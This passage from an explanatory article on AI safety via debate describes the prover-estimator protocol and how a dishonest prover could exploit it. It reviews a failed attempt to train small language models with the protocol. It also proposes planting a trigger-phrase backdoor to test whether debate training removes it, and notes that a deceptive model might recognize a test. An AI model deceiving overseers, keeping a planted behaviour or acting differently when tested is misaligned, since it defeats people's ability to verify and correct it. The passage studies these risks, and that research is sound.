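5. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the person decides whether it is true.

In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to

a × (v − p)

and the estimator's reward is the negative of this. Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The value of a is 1 if the prover called that probability too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it called it about right. To get v, the protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims at random from the estimator's new probabilities. If they support the current claim, v is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In the last round, v is the person's verdict. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so the person's judgment counts most.

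Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and gives no chance to all ten being true. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one subclaim is false. The prover picks a subclaim at random and claims that 90% is too high. If a person then judges that subclaim, the prover loses 0.1 if it is true (a 90% chance) and gains 0.9 if it is false (a 10% chance), so its average gain is zero.

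The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's probability. When the prover cannot find errors in the estimates, this is the only reward it can still get, and it earns it by answering correctly.

### The price of the protocol

An estimator can also defeat a true argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover wins to cases where its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

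If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error overturns it, so ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten subclaims. Long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs, may therefore be a poor fit for the protocol.

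The protocol may reject a true claim when an honest prover has only unstable arguments for it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer error. The estimator could also need too much computation. It needs only modestly more than the prover when there are few subclaims, but the theoretical limit on its computation grows exponentially with their number. Going from five to ten, with everything else unchanged, raises that limit about 65,000-fold.

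An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it. The corrected theory shows that the prover will answer almost all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium and the prover has stable arguments whose subclaims it can answer. This result holds on average over a given set of questions, so even a perfect implementation would not answer the sceptical argument, because the prover could still behave differently on other questions or outside the game.

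### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with this protocol and report that its assumptions did not hold. The prover and estimator began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, and debated answers to QuALITY reading questions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 took the place of the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

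Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator trained every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts on the subclaims. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Accuracy stayed around 60%, and the Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement |
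| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | The prover's reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed |
| The final judgment is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Running the larger one for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had the whole passage in its prompt.

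Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and that gradient-based training does not reliably find the equilibrium the theory describes. That could be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. On the schedule they describe, the smallest prover had at most about 20 rounds of training, and they say an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. Their abstract says the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed during training.

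They also trained the estimator on the judges' verdicts, whereas the protocol would reward it for limiting the prover's gains. Their debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. They list small models and limited compute among the likely causes of the failure. The safest interpretation is that these models could not break a claim into sensible parts, so the incentives could not take effect. DeepMind's results show that reinforcement learning can change how stronger models debate, though in a simpler game.

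### Testing behaviour without the reward

Experiments like these can show whether incentives change a model's behaviour. DeepMind's rewards changed what the proposer did even when they conflicted with its instructions, while Guan and Hou's had almost no effect on the prover. This matters because the case for debate assumes that models will respond to the game's incentives. But a higher score in the game would not show how the model behaves outside it.

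To test inner alignment, researchers would have to change the situation between training and evaluation. They could train a model to give false answers whenever a certain phrase appears, then train it by debate on questions without the phrase, and finally test it on questions that include the phrase. If the false answers returned, debate training would have left the planted behaviour in place despite good scores throughout. If they did not, that would be evidence that debate training can remove bad behaviour it never directly penalized.

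Even a success would be limited evidence, because a habit that researchers planted may be easier to remove than a goal that developed during training, and a deceptive model might recognize the final test as a test. A model could also behave well under every change researchers tried and badly under one that nobody had thought of.
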